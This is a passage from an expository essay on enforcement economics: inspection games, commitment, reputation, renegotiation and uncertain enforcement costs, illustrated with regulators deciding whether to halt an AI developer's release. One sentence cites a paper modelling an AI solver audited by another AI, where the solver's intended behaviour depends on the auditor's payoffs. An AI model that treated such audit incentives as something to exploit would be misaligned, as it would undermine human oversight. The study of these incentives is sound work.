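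If the fine doubles to 20, the firm is indifferent when 4 - 20p = 0, so the probability of inspection falls to 0.2. The regulator is still indifferent when 5q = 1, so the probability of violation stays at 0.2. If firms violated less often, the regulator would save money by not inspecting, and violating would then be profitable again.

The regulator doesn't gain from the higher fine either. It loses 1.2 per firm on average in both cases, but the higher fine results in a smaller inspectorate and slightly more harm to the public. With the lower fine, the regulator spends 0.4 on inspections and recovers 0.4 of the harm, leaving 0.8. With the higher fine, it spends 0.2 and recovers 0.2, leaving 1.0.

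Changing the regulator's own costs and benefits can reduce violations. If an inspection cost 0.5, the firm would violate with probability 0.1. The regulator's payoffs determine how often the firm violates, while the firm's payoffs determine how often the regulator inspects. The same pattern appears in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models one AI system that solves tasks and another that audits its work. A larger penalty for the solver makes an audit less likely, but the probability that the solver behaves as intended depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

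### What commitment would be worth

A regulator that could bind itself would do much better. Suppose it announces that it will inspect slightly more than 40% of firms, and everyone knows it must keep its word. A firm that violates the rule then expects a payoff slightly below 0, so all firms comply. The regulator's only loss is the cost of inspections, about 0.4 per firm, compared with a loss of 1.2 per firm without commitment.

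Higher fines also help a regulator that can commit to inspect. With a fine of 20, it needs to inspect only slightly more than 20% of firms, which halves its costs to about 0.2. Becker's advice to raise fines and save on inspections works here only because the regulator keeps inspecting even when every firm complies. Each visit then costs 1 and recovers nothing, so the regulator would rather cancel it. Kydland and Prescott described this problem as time inconsistency. Firms that foresee the cancelled visits start violating again, and the mixed equilibrium returns.

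*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar advantage in a more detailed model. When people ask an AI company to delete their data, the company is supposed to remove the data's influence from its trained model, which makes the model less accurate. An auditor can check this only with statistical tests that sometimes miss violations. The paper compares an auditor who keeps the intensity of inspection secret with one who announces it first, and proves that announcing it is more cost-effective. In simulations, the announced policy raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the company's by up to 75% over an existing benchmark. The first figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because a percentage gain can be almost any size when the starting payoff is close to zero. The paper also assumes that the auditor keeps to the announced policy, so the result measures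 the value of commitment but doesn't explain how an auditor could commit.

### Do penalties affect crime?

The political scientist George Tsebelis generalized the result of the inspection game. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), he distinguished two kinds of risk. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella faces a chance of rain that does not depend on his decision. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police who are trying to anticipate what drivers will do. He called the mistake of treating the second problem like the first the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), he concluded that the size of the penalty does not affect how often people break the law.

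The claim that higher fines don't reduce violations holds in the game above only once the fine exceeds 4, the firm's gain from violating. With a fine of 3, a firm would violate even if it were certain to be caught, because it would still keep 1 of that gain. Raising the fine from 3 to 10 therefore cuts violations from 100% to 20%.

Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, object that the result is misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent of each other. Their case is tax evasion, where a fine that hurts the taxpayer also brings money to the state. Suppose the regulator in the inspection game values the fine as revenue. Catching a violation is then worth 5 + 10 = 15 to it, so it is indifferent about inspecting when 15q = 1, and violations fall to about 6.7%. Doubling the fine raises that value to 25 and reduces violations further,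 to 4%, even though the probability of inspection still falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

Another objection is to the assumption that a firm either violates or does not, and that every inspection costs the same. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, let the offender choose how serious the violation is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with each extra step worth less to him than the last. Detection also becomes more expensive as it becomes more certain. In this version a higher sanction lowers both the violation and the enforcement, even if the two sides choose at the same time. In one of their numerical examples the sanction is 0.8, the violation 0.73 and the probability of detection 0.40. If we double the sanction and solve the same equations, the violation falls to about 0.59 and the probability of detection to about 0.34. The drop in enforcement offsets only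 part of the extra deterrence.

Tsebelis defended his result in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two further models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two strategies. In both, higher penalties again changed what the police did but not the level of crime. The finding therefore does not depend on the simplest table, but Leshem and Tabbach's example shows that it does depend on details that would be a poor basis for policy, such as whether inspection costs rise in a straight line. *A Fine is a Price*, a paper on how fines change behaviour, draws on the same idea but concludes more modestly that a new penalty changes everyone's decisions at once, so crime may fall by less than one would expect from looking at a single offender.

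Higher penalties can also do harm. Many environmental regulators rely on firms to report their own emissions, and Heyes cites work by Livernois and McKenna showing that higher penalties for pollution can then increase pollution, because they weaken the incentive to report honestly. Repeated dealings also complicate matters. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm meets the same inspector in every period, and the inspector may lack the capacity to do more audits.

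### Audits that nobody has promised

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde analysed the inspection problem for tax authorities in *The Tax Compliance Game* (1986). In their model, the authority sees the income that each taxpayer reports and then decides whether to audit. It audits low reports only if enough of them are false to cover the cost of auditing, so some taxpayers still cheat in equilibrium. Because the authority counts fines as revenue, a higher fine reduces both cheating and audits, as in the example where the regulator valued the fine.

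Their model also includes taxpayers who report honestly out of habit. If there are enough of them, audits can stop being worthwhile, which leaves the other taxpayers free to cheat. The same can happen in the inspection game. Suppose 90% of firms would comply regardless, and the other 10% calculate whether to comply. Even if all of that 10% violated, an average inspection would recover 0.5 and cost 1. So the regulator never inspects, every calculating firm violates, and no fine, however large, makes any difference unless the regulator gains from collecting it.

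Khalil reached a related conclusion about contracts in *Auditing without Commitment* (1997). A buyer who cannot observe a supplier's costs may want to audit the supplier's claims about them. If the contract guaranteed that the supplier would tell the truth, the buyer would have no reason to pay for an audit, and the supplier would then have no reason to tell the truth. A buyer who cannot commit to audits must therefore accept some false claims.

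Baker and Miceli asked how the standard advice on criminal penalties changes when the government's promises have to be credible. If fines are the only punishment, the government catches fewer offenders than in the standard model, and crime is higher. If it can also use prison, apprehension rates and sentences may be either higher or lower, probably because the state has to pay for prison, unlike fines.

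### When flexibility is better

Commitment was worth 0.8 per firm in the inspection game, but it isn't always an advantage. Leshem and Tabbach consider violations that the enforcer can see before it decides how hard to investigate. Police learn how much a thief took, and an environmental agency can measure an oil spill before it starts looking for whoever caused it. Such an enforcer can either commit in advance to one level of investigation for all cases or wait and adjust its effort to the damage.

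Waiting can deter too. An offender who knows that a large theft will bring a large investigation has a reason to steal less, and the enforcer then saves money by investigating less. With the numerical example used above and the original sanction of 0.8, the three possible arrangements lead to these results:

| | Size of the violation | Probability of detection | Enforcer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
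| Both choose at the same time | 0.73 | 0.40 | -0.6 |
| Enforcer commits first | 0.44 | 0.58 | -0.5 |
| Offender moves first, enforcer responds | 0.49 | 0.30 | -0.4 |

Commitment produces the smallest violation, but the enforcer may spend so much on detection that it would rather have waited. Whether committing is better than waiting depends mainly on the sanction and the cost of detection. If the sanction is low, offenders hardly react to the announced level of investigation, so the enforcer gains little by announcing one. When the offender's gain rises in proportion to the violation and the cost of detection rises with the square of its probability, the enforcer should commit only if the sanction is more than a quarter of the gain. If the cost of detection instead rises in proportion to its probability, as in the inspection game above, commitment is always better.

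In Leshem and Tabbach's model, the enforcer can commit only to the same effort in every case. An enforcer that could bind itself to investigate serious violations and ignore trivial ones might get the benefits of both arrangements, but they think such a promise would be costly to establish and hard to believe. They also suggest their model may help explain why violence in Mexico rose after President Calderón began his campaign against drug trafficking in late 2006, since an offender who faces a fixed level of enforcement has less reason to avoid serious violations. They offer this as an illustration and did not test it against other explanations.

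For a regulator of AI developers, the choice of enforcement effort depends on whether violations come to light on their own. When a release causes visible damage, the regulator can match its effort to the damage. But it has nothing to respond to when a developer skips tests and no harm has followed yet, so it has to decide how often to inspect.

### What people do when the stakes change

The mixed equilibrium predicts that a higher fine will change only the regulator's behaviour. The firm should violate as often as before, even though it is the one that pays the fine. Goeree and Holt tested a prediction of this kind in *Ten Little Treasures* with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two options. The first player earns 80 cents if the choices match and 40 if they differ, while the second earns 40 cents if they match and 80 if they differ. Each player should choose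 each option half the time, and players in both roles chose the first option 48% of the time.

Goeree and Holt then raised the first player's payoff for matching on the first option from 80 cents to $3.20 and left everything else unchanged. In equilibrium, the first player should still choose that option half the time, while the second player should choose it only 12.5% of the time. In the experiment, 96% of first players and 16% of second players chose it. When Goeree and Holt instead lowered the payoff to 44 cents, the share of first players choosing that option fell to 8%, against a prediction of 50%, and the share of second players rose to 80%, against a prediction of 91%.

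The players whose payoffs had changed reacted strongly, although in theory they should not have reacted at all, and their opponents adjusted roughly as predicted. If firms and regulators behave the same way, a higher fine will reduce both violations and inspections. However, the players played only once and for small sums, and a company that deals with the same agency for years has more opportunity to notice that inspectors have stopped coming.

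Rauhut and Junker tested Tsebelis's claim in two laboratory experiments with inspection games, reported in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009). The level of punishment affected offenders as well as inspectors. They explain this by limits to people's strategic reasoning, and computer simulations of players with such limits supported the explanation. On this view, heavier fines deter partly because offenders do not think far enough ahead to expect fewer inspections. This supports high fines less strongly for a large company than for a motorist, because a company with a legal department may think further ahead.

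### When punishing is costly too

So far the fine has cost the regulator nothing to impose. If imposing it costs c, for lawyers, appeals and the disruption that follows, catching a violation is worth 5 - c to the regulator instead of 5, and the equilibrium violation rate rises from 1/5 to 1/(5 - c). When c is 3, as in the release example, firms violate half the time. The inspection rate stays at 40% because the firms' payoffs have not changed, but the regulator's average loss rises from 1.2 to 3.

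Higher fines can increase violations. A firm that faces a larger fine has more reason to fight it, so the cost of imposing a fine may grow with its size. If a fine of 10 costs the regulator 1 and a fine of 20 costs it 2, doubling the fine raises the violation rate from 25% to 33% and halves the inspections.

If punishing a violation cost the regulator 4, an inspection that was certain to find one would only just break even. Between 4 and 5, the regulator would still punish a violation it learned about for free, but it would not spend anything to look for one. Above 5, it would not punish at all.

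The release example is well past that last point, because a halt would cause a larger loss than it prevents. If the regulator inspected the firm and found the violation, it would not halt the release, so inspecting would recover none of the loss. It therefore doesn't inspect, the firm violates, and the regulator loses 6 whether the stated penalty is 10 or 1,000. Even a law that forced it to inspect every firm would not help. The firm would still violate, knowing the regulator would not act on what it found, and the regulator's loss would rise from 6 to 7.

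## When does repetition make costly enforcement worthwhile?

A halt that costs 3 and saves 1 isn't worthwhile for an enforcer that will never deal with another firm. Most enforcers do deal with others, and those firms can see how it treated earlier ones. A halt might then deter enough later violations to justify its cost.

### What one lapse costs

Suppose the release example repeats every period forever, each time with a new firm that knows what happened before. Firms comply as long as the enforcer has halted every past violation. Once it lets one pass, every later firm violates, and the enforcer lets those violations pass too.

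Suppose a firm now violates the rule. If the enforcer halts the model, it gets -8 in this period and 0 in every later one. If it lets the violation pass, it gets -6 in this period and in every later one. Halting therefore leaves the enforcer 2 worse off now but 6 better off in each later period.

What those savings are worth today depends on the enforcer's discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period relative to this one. If we call it δ, the period after next counts for δ², and so on. Saving 6 in every later period is then worth 6(δ + δ² + δ³ + ...) = 6δ/(1 - δ) today. The halt is worthwhile if this is at least 2, which means that δ must be at least 1/4. If k is the net cost of enforcing and h the harm per violation, the general condition is

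δ ≥ k/(k + h).

When the condition holds, these plans are subgame perfect. Firms comply because they expect a halt if they break the rule. If the enforcer once fails to order one, firms stop expecting halts, and the enforcer has no reason to order one later because doing so would not restore their belief. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, give an equivalent condition for a monopolist that starts loss-making price wars to keep competitors away.

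If a halt costs 19 instead of 3, k rises from 2 to 18 and the enforcer needs a discount factor of at least 3/4. Only the cost of the present halt matters, because if it works there will be no later halts. One unusually expensive case can therefore end a policy that would have lasted through many ordinary cases.

Assuming that a single lapse leads all later firms to violate makes enforcement easier to justify, because it raises the enforcer's loss from being lenient. If a lapse led only the next firm to violate, the enforcer would need a discount factor of at least 1/3 to justify a net cost of 2. To justify a net cost of 18 with a discount factor of 0.9, it would have to expect a lapse to lead at least the next four firms to violate.

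### What lowers the discount factor

The discount factor depends on how impatient the enforcer is, how soon the next case will come up, and whether the enforcer will still be there. If an enforcer values next year at 0.9 of this one and a case comes up every year, its discount factor is 0.9. If cases are three years apart, it is about 0.73, slightly too low to justify a net cost of 18. If they are fourteen years apart, it is about 0.23, too low even for a net cost of 2. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that a reputation is worth more to a firm that can use it more often.

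A short term of office has a similar effect. An official who has an even chance of leaving before next year's case, and who cares only about what happens while he is in charge, has a discount factor of 0.45 instead of 0.9. He would still order a halt at a net cost of 2, but not at a net cost of 18. After he leaves, his successor at the agency will face the consequences of his decision.

The discount factor can fall further if the enforcer believes it is making its last big decision. A safety committee may think that the next release will settle who wins the market, and that its rules will hardly matter afterwards. If it sees only a one-in-five chance that a comparable case will follow, its discount factor is at most 0.2. A halt then is also likely to cost more than usual, which raises the discount factor needed to make enforcement worthwhile.

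### Many outcomes pass the test

An enforcer that meets the condition can sustain a policy of halting every violation, but it may not. Suppose every firm expects to get away with a violation, and the enforcer expects later firms to violate whatever it does. Halting a violation would then gain the enforcer nothing, so it never halts one, as the firms expected. This is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, however patient the enforcer is.

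There are many other equilibria. For example, a patient enforcer might let every tenth firm violate the rule and halt any other violator, and all firms would expect this. Milgrom and Roberts show that a sufficiently patient monopolist has uncountably many equilibria of this kind, and they conclude that the test "lacks any effective predictive power" when the game has no end.

Game theorists call such results folk theorems, because they were common knowledge in the field before anyone published them. Manea's lecture slides, *Reputation*, give a version for one long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones. In the release example, this means a patient enough enforcer could end up with almost any average payoff between -6, where every firm violates, and 0, where every firm complies. The outcome depends on what firms expect, and the theory does not explain where their expectations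 come from.

### Forgiving and starting afresh

Now suppose the same firm returns in every period and can talk to the enforcer. After the firm violates the rule, the enforcer is supposed to halt the model, which would give the firm -6 and the enforcer -8. The firm proposes that the enforcer overlook the violation this once, in return for compliance from then on. That would give the firm 4 and the enforcer -6, and the firm would comply afterward in either case. Both would be better off, so the enforcer is tempted to agree. But if the firm expects the enforcer to agree, it has no reason to comply in the first place.

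In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) objected to the standard theory because subgame perfection ensures only that no player would back out of a punishment alone, not that the players wouldn't back out together. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never follow one of its plans when another of its plans would be better for both.

Their main theorem describes which outcomes patient players can sustain under this stricter standard. Roughly, for each player there must be a punishment that keeps his payoff below its normal level however he responds, while leaving the other player no worse off than normal. A halt fails this test because it gives the enforcer -8, and its normal payoff is 0. A fine paid to the enforcer is harder to bargain away. If they cancelled it, the enforcer would lose what the firm saved, so they couldn't both gain.

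Cooperation can therefore survive renegotiation if the players can find the right punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, a cheater can atone by cooperating for several rounds while the other player cheats. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that almost every finite game between two sufficiently patient players has an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof and corrected it with slightly stronger conditions. Economists also disagree about how to model the bargaining, which *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes as a longstanding challenge.

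Forgiving a violation hurts the enforcer more when other firms are watching. If they see the agreement to forgive as a lapse in enforcement, the enforcer cannot simply start afresh with all of them. A confidential settlement avoids this problem, which makes it attractive to the enforcer but also weakens deterrence.

### The chain-store paradox

The calculations so far assumed there was always a chance of another case. In *The chain store paradox*, Selten (1978) asked what happens if everyone knows which case will be the last. In his story, a chain has shops in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. The chain would like to fight the first few competitors as a warning to the rest.

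The same reasoning applies to an enforcer that will deal with exactly twenty firms. If the twentieth violates, the enforcer lets it pass because there are no later firms to deter. The twentieth firm will therefore violate whatever happened before. Halting the nineteenth firm's model would not deter it, so the enforcer lets the nineteenth firm's violation pass too. The same argument applies to each earlier firm, back to the first. All twenty violate, and the enforcer loses 120 in total.

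Few people would expect this to happen. In the abstract of a 1974 working paper with the same title, Selten wrote of a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning, and suggested that an explanation would need a theory of limited rationality. In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a lecture for MIT students, Wolitzky (2024) imagines a chain that faces 1,000 competitors and has fought each of the first 100. By backward induction, the next competitor should still expect no fight and enter, even though that prediction has been wrong 100 times.

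The problem arises because the enforcer knows which case will be the last. A short horizon alone would not cause it. If each case instead has a one-in-twenty chance of being the last, the enforcer will still see twenty cases on average, but there will always be a 95% chance of another. Its discount factor can therefore be as high as 0.95, which is more than enough to sustain enforcement even at a net cost of 18.

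### A small chance of a strict enforcer

Selten's argument also requires every firm to be certain that the enforcer would lose by ordering a halt. Two papers published together in 1982 dropped this assumption. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, by Kreps and Wilson (1982), competitors think the monopolist might gain from a fight. In Milgrom and Roberts's paper, they think it might be following a fixed rule. In both models, a very small doubt is enough to restore deterrence for most of the game.

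In the release example, a strict enforcer is one that always halts violations, like the resentful enforcer that got satisfaction from punishing defiance. An ordinary enforcer has the payoffs used so far. Firms cannot tell which type they face and believe it is strict with probability p. Kreps and Wilson's basic model has no discounting, so all periods count equally.

Only a strict enforcer would halt the last firm's model, so that firm complies if p is above 0.4, the same threshold as in the first version of the example.

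With two firms left, an ordinary enforcer may want to pass for a strict one. Suppose p is 0.2. If the ordinary enforcer always halted the first firm's model, a halt would reveal nothing, so the last firm would still put p at 0.2 and violate, and the cost of the halt would be wasted. If it never halted that model, a halt would prove that the enforcer was strict, and the last firm would comply. An ordinary enforcer would then do better to order a halt, for a total of -8, than to let both violations pass, for -12. So in equilibrium it must randomise, with a probability of halting such that a halt raises the last firm's estimate of p to exactly 0.4.

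By Bayes' rule, this requires an overall halt probability of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The strict type accounts for 0.2 of this and the ordinary type for 0.3, so an ordinary enforcer halts with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The first firm faces a 50% chance of a halt, which is above 40%, so it complies. The last firm therefore learns nothing new about the enforcer, and it violates.

With two firms left, the chance of a halt is p/0.4, which exceeds 0.4 if p is above 0.4² = 0.16. Each additional firm multiplies this threshold for p by 0.4, so with n firms left, the next one complies if p is above 0.4ⁿ.

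| Firms left | Chance of a strict enforcer needed for the next firm to comply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 5 | about 1% |
| 8 | about 0.07% |

Suppose the enforcer faces twenty firms, each of which thinks there is a 2% chance that the enforcer is strict. The first sixteen comply, and violations occur only among the last four. An ordinary enforcer expects to lose 24 over the whole game, compared with 120 if the firms were sure it was not strict.

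Milgrom and Roberts also calculated how many times firms would test an enforcer that never gave in. If no firm gained more from violating than the one in the release example, then by their formula firms would commit at most 7 violations when the initial chance that the enforcer was strict was about one in a thousand, and at most 15 when it was about one in a million. Each halt makes firms more confident that the next violation will bring another.

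A high enforcement cost weakens this effect. At a net cost of 18, a halt is worthwhile only if it prevents more than three later violations. Kreps and Wilson find that firms still comply when enough other firms remain, but the last few rounds become more complicated and the simple rule above no longer applies. If the enforcer discounts the future, its reputation collapses when the discount factor is below k/(k + h). The thresholds are 1/4 and 3/4, as in the game without an end, so the enforcer must still be patient even when firms are unsure of its type.

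The result also depends on what kind of doubt the firms have about the enforcer. If they saw a 2% chance that it never halts anything, that doubt would not help the enforcer at all. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could produce almost any outcome by choosing the doubt cleverly.

### Reputations in the laboratory

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) tested this kind of reasoning with loans. A borrower met a new lender in each of eight rounds. Some borrowers, the honest type, had payoffs that made repayment their best choice, and the others could earn more in any single round by defaulting. In some sessions, lenders knew that one borrower in three was honest. The other borrowers mostly repaid in the early rounds and defaulted more often near the end, roughly as the theory predicts.

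The predictions fitted best when Camerer and Weigelt assumed that lenders expected about 17% of the borrowers with dishonest payoffs to repay anyway. People seem to have doubts of their own, beyond those the experimenter gives them.

Repaying a loan differs from punishing a violator, though. In 1994, Jung, Kagel and Levin ran a version of the chain-store game itself. Monopolists who lost money by fighting still often fought early competitors, but play departed from the predicted equilibrium in several ways. Neither experiment involved a committee or an agency that had to explain its losses.

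### When the firm has a reputation too

A large developer that meets the same regulator year after year may also want a reputation for not backing down. Kreps and Wilson studied this case by having the monopolist face a single competitor that might be the type to enter the market no matter what. Each side then holds out, hoping the other will give in, and both lose money in the meantime.

They solved a version with a great many small encounters in quick succession. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 1% chance that the enforcer is strict, and the enforcer thinks there is a 1% chance that the firm always violates. With the payoffs of the release example, their formulas imply a 97% chance that the firm gives in at once. If the net cost of enforcing rises from 2 to 18 and nothing else changes, there is instead a 90% chance that the enforcer gives in at once.

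### How much a patient enforcer can count on

The 1982 results rest on particular assumptions about the possible types of enforcer. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a bound that holds much more widely. If there is any positive chance that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to commit to, then in every Nash equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets almost as much as it would if it could commit. The enforcer's payoff is therefore close to 0, which rules out nearly all the outcomes the folk theorem allows.

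Wolitzky's proof is short, and the numbers from the release example illustrate it. Suppose the enforcer halts every violation. A firm violates only if it thinks the chance of a halt is at most 0.4. Each halt therefore multiplies the firms' belief that the enforcer is strict by at least 1/0.4 = 2.5, by Bayes' rule. A belief that starts at 1% can grow by that factor at most five times without exceeding 100%, so at most five firms ever violate.

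The enforcer therefore loses at most 40 in total, however many firms follow. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average loss is at most about 0.4 per period, whereas an enforcer without a reputation could lose 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum average loss is about 3.3, so the guarantee is much weaker for an impatient enforcer.

Levine and Fudenberg add a caveat for games in which players move one after the other, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer. This does no harm in the release example. A firm that complies never sees what the enforcer would have done, but the enforcer only wanted compliance. It can be a problem for promises, however. Suppose an agency offers quick approval to developers that report their test failures honestly. If no developer trusts the offer, none reports a failure, and the agency never gets a chance to show that it keeps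 its word.

Outsiders often cannot see clearly what an enforcer did. For example, they may learn that a company delayed a release but not whether its safety committee insisted on it. According to Wolitzky, a version of the bound still holds when firms see only noisy signals of the enforcer's actions. But he also presents a 2004 theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson which shows that such reputations eventually disappear. Once firms are almost sure that the enforcer is strict, one bad signal hardly changes their minds, so an ordinary enforcer can skip enforcing the rule with little harm to its reputation. It does this repeatedly, though perhaps rarely, and over a long enough time firms learn from its record that it isn't strict.

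The enforcer can still do well on average, because a patient player may collect most of the benefit before its reputation fades. Wolitzky also describes two ways reputations can last. In one, the enforcer's type may change occasionally, as when an agency gets a new head, so firms are never entirely sure of its type and the enforcer has to keep proving itself. In the other, firms remember only the recent past, so the enforcer may behave well until its record is clean, exploit the resulting trust, and start again.

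### Regulators that remember

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, applied repeated games to agencies and firms that can help each other. An agency can be flexible and accept a cheaper way to cut pollution, or it can insist on the letter of the law. The firm can comply in good faith or evade. Scholz illustrated this with figures based loosely on two Californian pollution cases, giving the firm's yearly cost and the pollution avoided, which is what the agency cares about:

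| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

In a single encounter, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by insisting on the rules, whatever the other side does. They end up in a legal battle that leaves both worse off than cooperation would. If they meet repeatedly and any breach ends cooperation for good, each side needs a discount factor of at least 1/2 to keep cooperating.

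Scholz's agency can punish more easily than the enforcer in the release example can. When a firm evades, the agency does better by insisting on the rules, so its threat would be credible even in a single encounter. Its difficulty is staying flexible with firms that behave well and ceasing to fight once an offender has reformed. Scholz therefore recommends a strategy that is "at once vengeful and forgiving".

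He also cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, who had worked at the US price-control agency during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always break it, and the remaining 75% would obey only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. If he was right, an agency that spares a few persistent offenders risks losing the compliance of most other firms.

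A regulator can also use a firm's history by watching past offenders more closely. Winston Harrington modelled this in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain why American firms seemed to obey pollution rules much of the time although inspections were rare and fines rarer still. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and treats one more strictly. A firm caught in violation moves to the stricter group and can return by complying.

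For example, suppose the gain from a violation is 4 and the fine is 10, as in the inspection game. In each period, the regulator inspects 20% of the firms on its ordinary list and moves violators to a watch list without fining them. It inspects 30% of the firms on the watch list, fines violators 10, and returns a firm to the ordinary list if an inspection finds it in compliance. By Becker's condition, no firm should comply, because even on the watch list the expected fine is only 3, which is less than the gain of 4.

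But a firm on the watch list also wants to get back to the ordinary list, where it can violate without a fine. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is enough to make it comply while on the watch list. Firms then spend 60% of their time on the ordinary list, where they violate, and 40% on the watch list, where they comply. The regulator inspects 24% of firms on average and never collects a fine. If it inspected all firms at that rate and fined every violator it caught, none would comply.

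Harrington's model, however, assumes that the regulator sticks to its inspection plan, which is not obviously credible. If firms on the watch list comply, inspecting them uncovers no violations, so a regulator that cares about results would rather inspect other firms.

### Why offending stays low after a conviction

Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, offer a reason why a regulator might keep inspecting when it expects to find little. They start from evidence that offending often falls after a successful prosecution or police crackdown and stays low for a while after the campaign ends. Studies of bakers accused of fixing prices and paper mills fined for pollution suggest that firms also react to penalties imposed on others.

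In Dilmé and Garrett's model, one long-lived regulator faces a new firm in each period and benefits from convictions. Firms see past convictions but not inspections that found nothing. If every inspection cost the same, firms would offend as often as if the game were played only once. But resuming inspections after a pause costs extra, because the regulator has to hire specialists, study the industry and plan the work.

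Suppose that, in the earlier inspection game, a regulator that was idle in the last period must pay 1 to start, on top of the 1 that each inspection costs. If firms know that it was idle, they violate 40% of the time, because at any lower rate it isn't worth the regulator's cost to start. The rate stays at 20% if firms know that the regulator was already inspecting.

These figures don't account for the future, but Dilmé and Garrett find a similar pattern in the repeated game. Firms learn from a conviction that the regulator is active, so they offend less. The regulator keeps inspecting for a time to avoid paying the start-up cost again. As periods pass without a conviction, firms begin to suspect that it has stopped inspecting, and offending climbs back to its old level and stays there until the next conviction. The period of low offending disappears as the start-up cost approaches zero.

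Dilmé and Garrett assume that regulators want convictions because agencies and police forces often get credit for the cases they win. They also consider a regulator that cares only about preventing offences. The same cycles can occur, since the regulator may inspect to win a conviction that deters other firms. But there are also equilibria in which firms would ignore a conviction, so the regulator never inspects and nothing deters them.

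## What if nobody knows what enforcing will cost when the time comes?

So far the net cost of enforcing has been a fixed number that both sides knew in advance. Real enforcers rarely know it when they announce a rule. The cost of halting an AI model depends on how many customers rely on it, whether a rival product can replace it and how much of the harm is still to come. Much of this becomes clear only after the model is released.

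Two variations on the release example change only the net cost of enforcing, which was 2. Chance now sets this cost after the violation, and the enforcer sees it before deciding whether to order a halt. When the firm decides whether to violate, it knows only the odds. It still gains 4 by violating and loses 10 if the enforcer halts its model, so it complies if it thinks the probability of a halt is above 0.4.

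### Why the average cost misleads

In the first variation, which we can call the customer case, the cost depends on whether many customers have already built the model into their products. A halt leaves the enforcer 4 worse off if they have and 1 better off if they haven't, and both are equally likely. Half the time, then, the enforcer finds that a halt is worthwhile and orders one. The firm can therefore expect 4 - 5 = -1 from violating, and it complies. Putting the average net cost of 1.5 into the test for a one-off threat would wrongly suggest that the threat is empty, because the enforcer never faces that average.

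In the discovery case, the cost depends on how soon the enforcer learns of the violation. With probability 0.7 it learns late, and a halt leaves it 1 worse off. With probability 0.3 it learns early enough to prevent most of the harm, and a halt leaves it 4 better off. The enforcer therefore halts only 30% of violations, so the firm can expect 4 - 3 = 1 from violating. It violates even though the average net cost of a halt is -0.5, which makes the threat look credible.

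| | Customer case | Discovery case |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of enforcing | +4 or -1, equally likely | +1 (70%) or -4 (30%) |
| Average net cost | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| Chance of a halt after a violation | 50% | 30% |
| Firm's expected payoff from violating | -1 | 1 |
| Enforcer's expected payoff | 0 | -4.8 |

The threat deters the firm if the probability that enforcing has a net cost of zero or less is greater than the firm's gain from breaking the rule divided by its penalty. How far the cost is above or below zero makes no difference. If early discovery left the enforcer 400 better off instead of 4, the firm would still face a 30% chance of a halt.

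The size of the penalty now matters, although it didn't when the net cost was fixed at 2. If the penalty rose from 10 to 20, a 20% chance of a halt would be enough, and the threat in the discovery case would deter. This works only if the harsher penalty doesn't also raise the enforcer's cost of halting.

An enforcer that has to decide before it learns the cost should use the average. It would never order a halt in the customer case. In the discovery case it would order one after every violation, because it would gain 0.5 on average, so the firm would comply. Learning the cost first lowers the enforcer's expected payoff there from 0 to -4.8.

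The firm must also be unable to predict the cost of enforcing. If it could tell in advance whether customers would adopt the model quickly, it would break the rule only when they would. A firm that could speed up adoption, for example by giving the model away for the first week, would have even less reason to fear enforcement.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling worked out the same threshold in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He explained that someone might threaten only a chance of punishment because threats sometimes fail, and a threatener who is bound to act must then bear the cost. Suppose a halt has a net cost of 18 and 30% of firms violate whatever the enforcer threatens. An enforcer bound to halt every violation would lose 0.3 × (6 + 18) = 7.2 per firm on average, which is more than the 6 it would lose by tolerating all violations. If it could bind itself to halt slightly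 more than 40% of violations at random, it would deter the same firms and lose only about 4. Threatening only a chance of a halt lets the enforcer scale down a punishment that may be too large.

Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. His main example is limited war between nuclear powers. Neither side would choose general war, but fighting raises the risk that an accident or misunderstanding will start one, and this risk can deter. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) apply the idea to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in a numerical model, which suggests that the crisis came very close to the brink of war.

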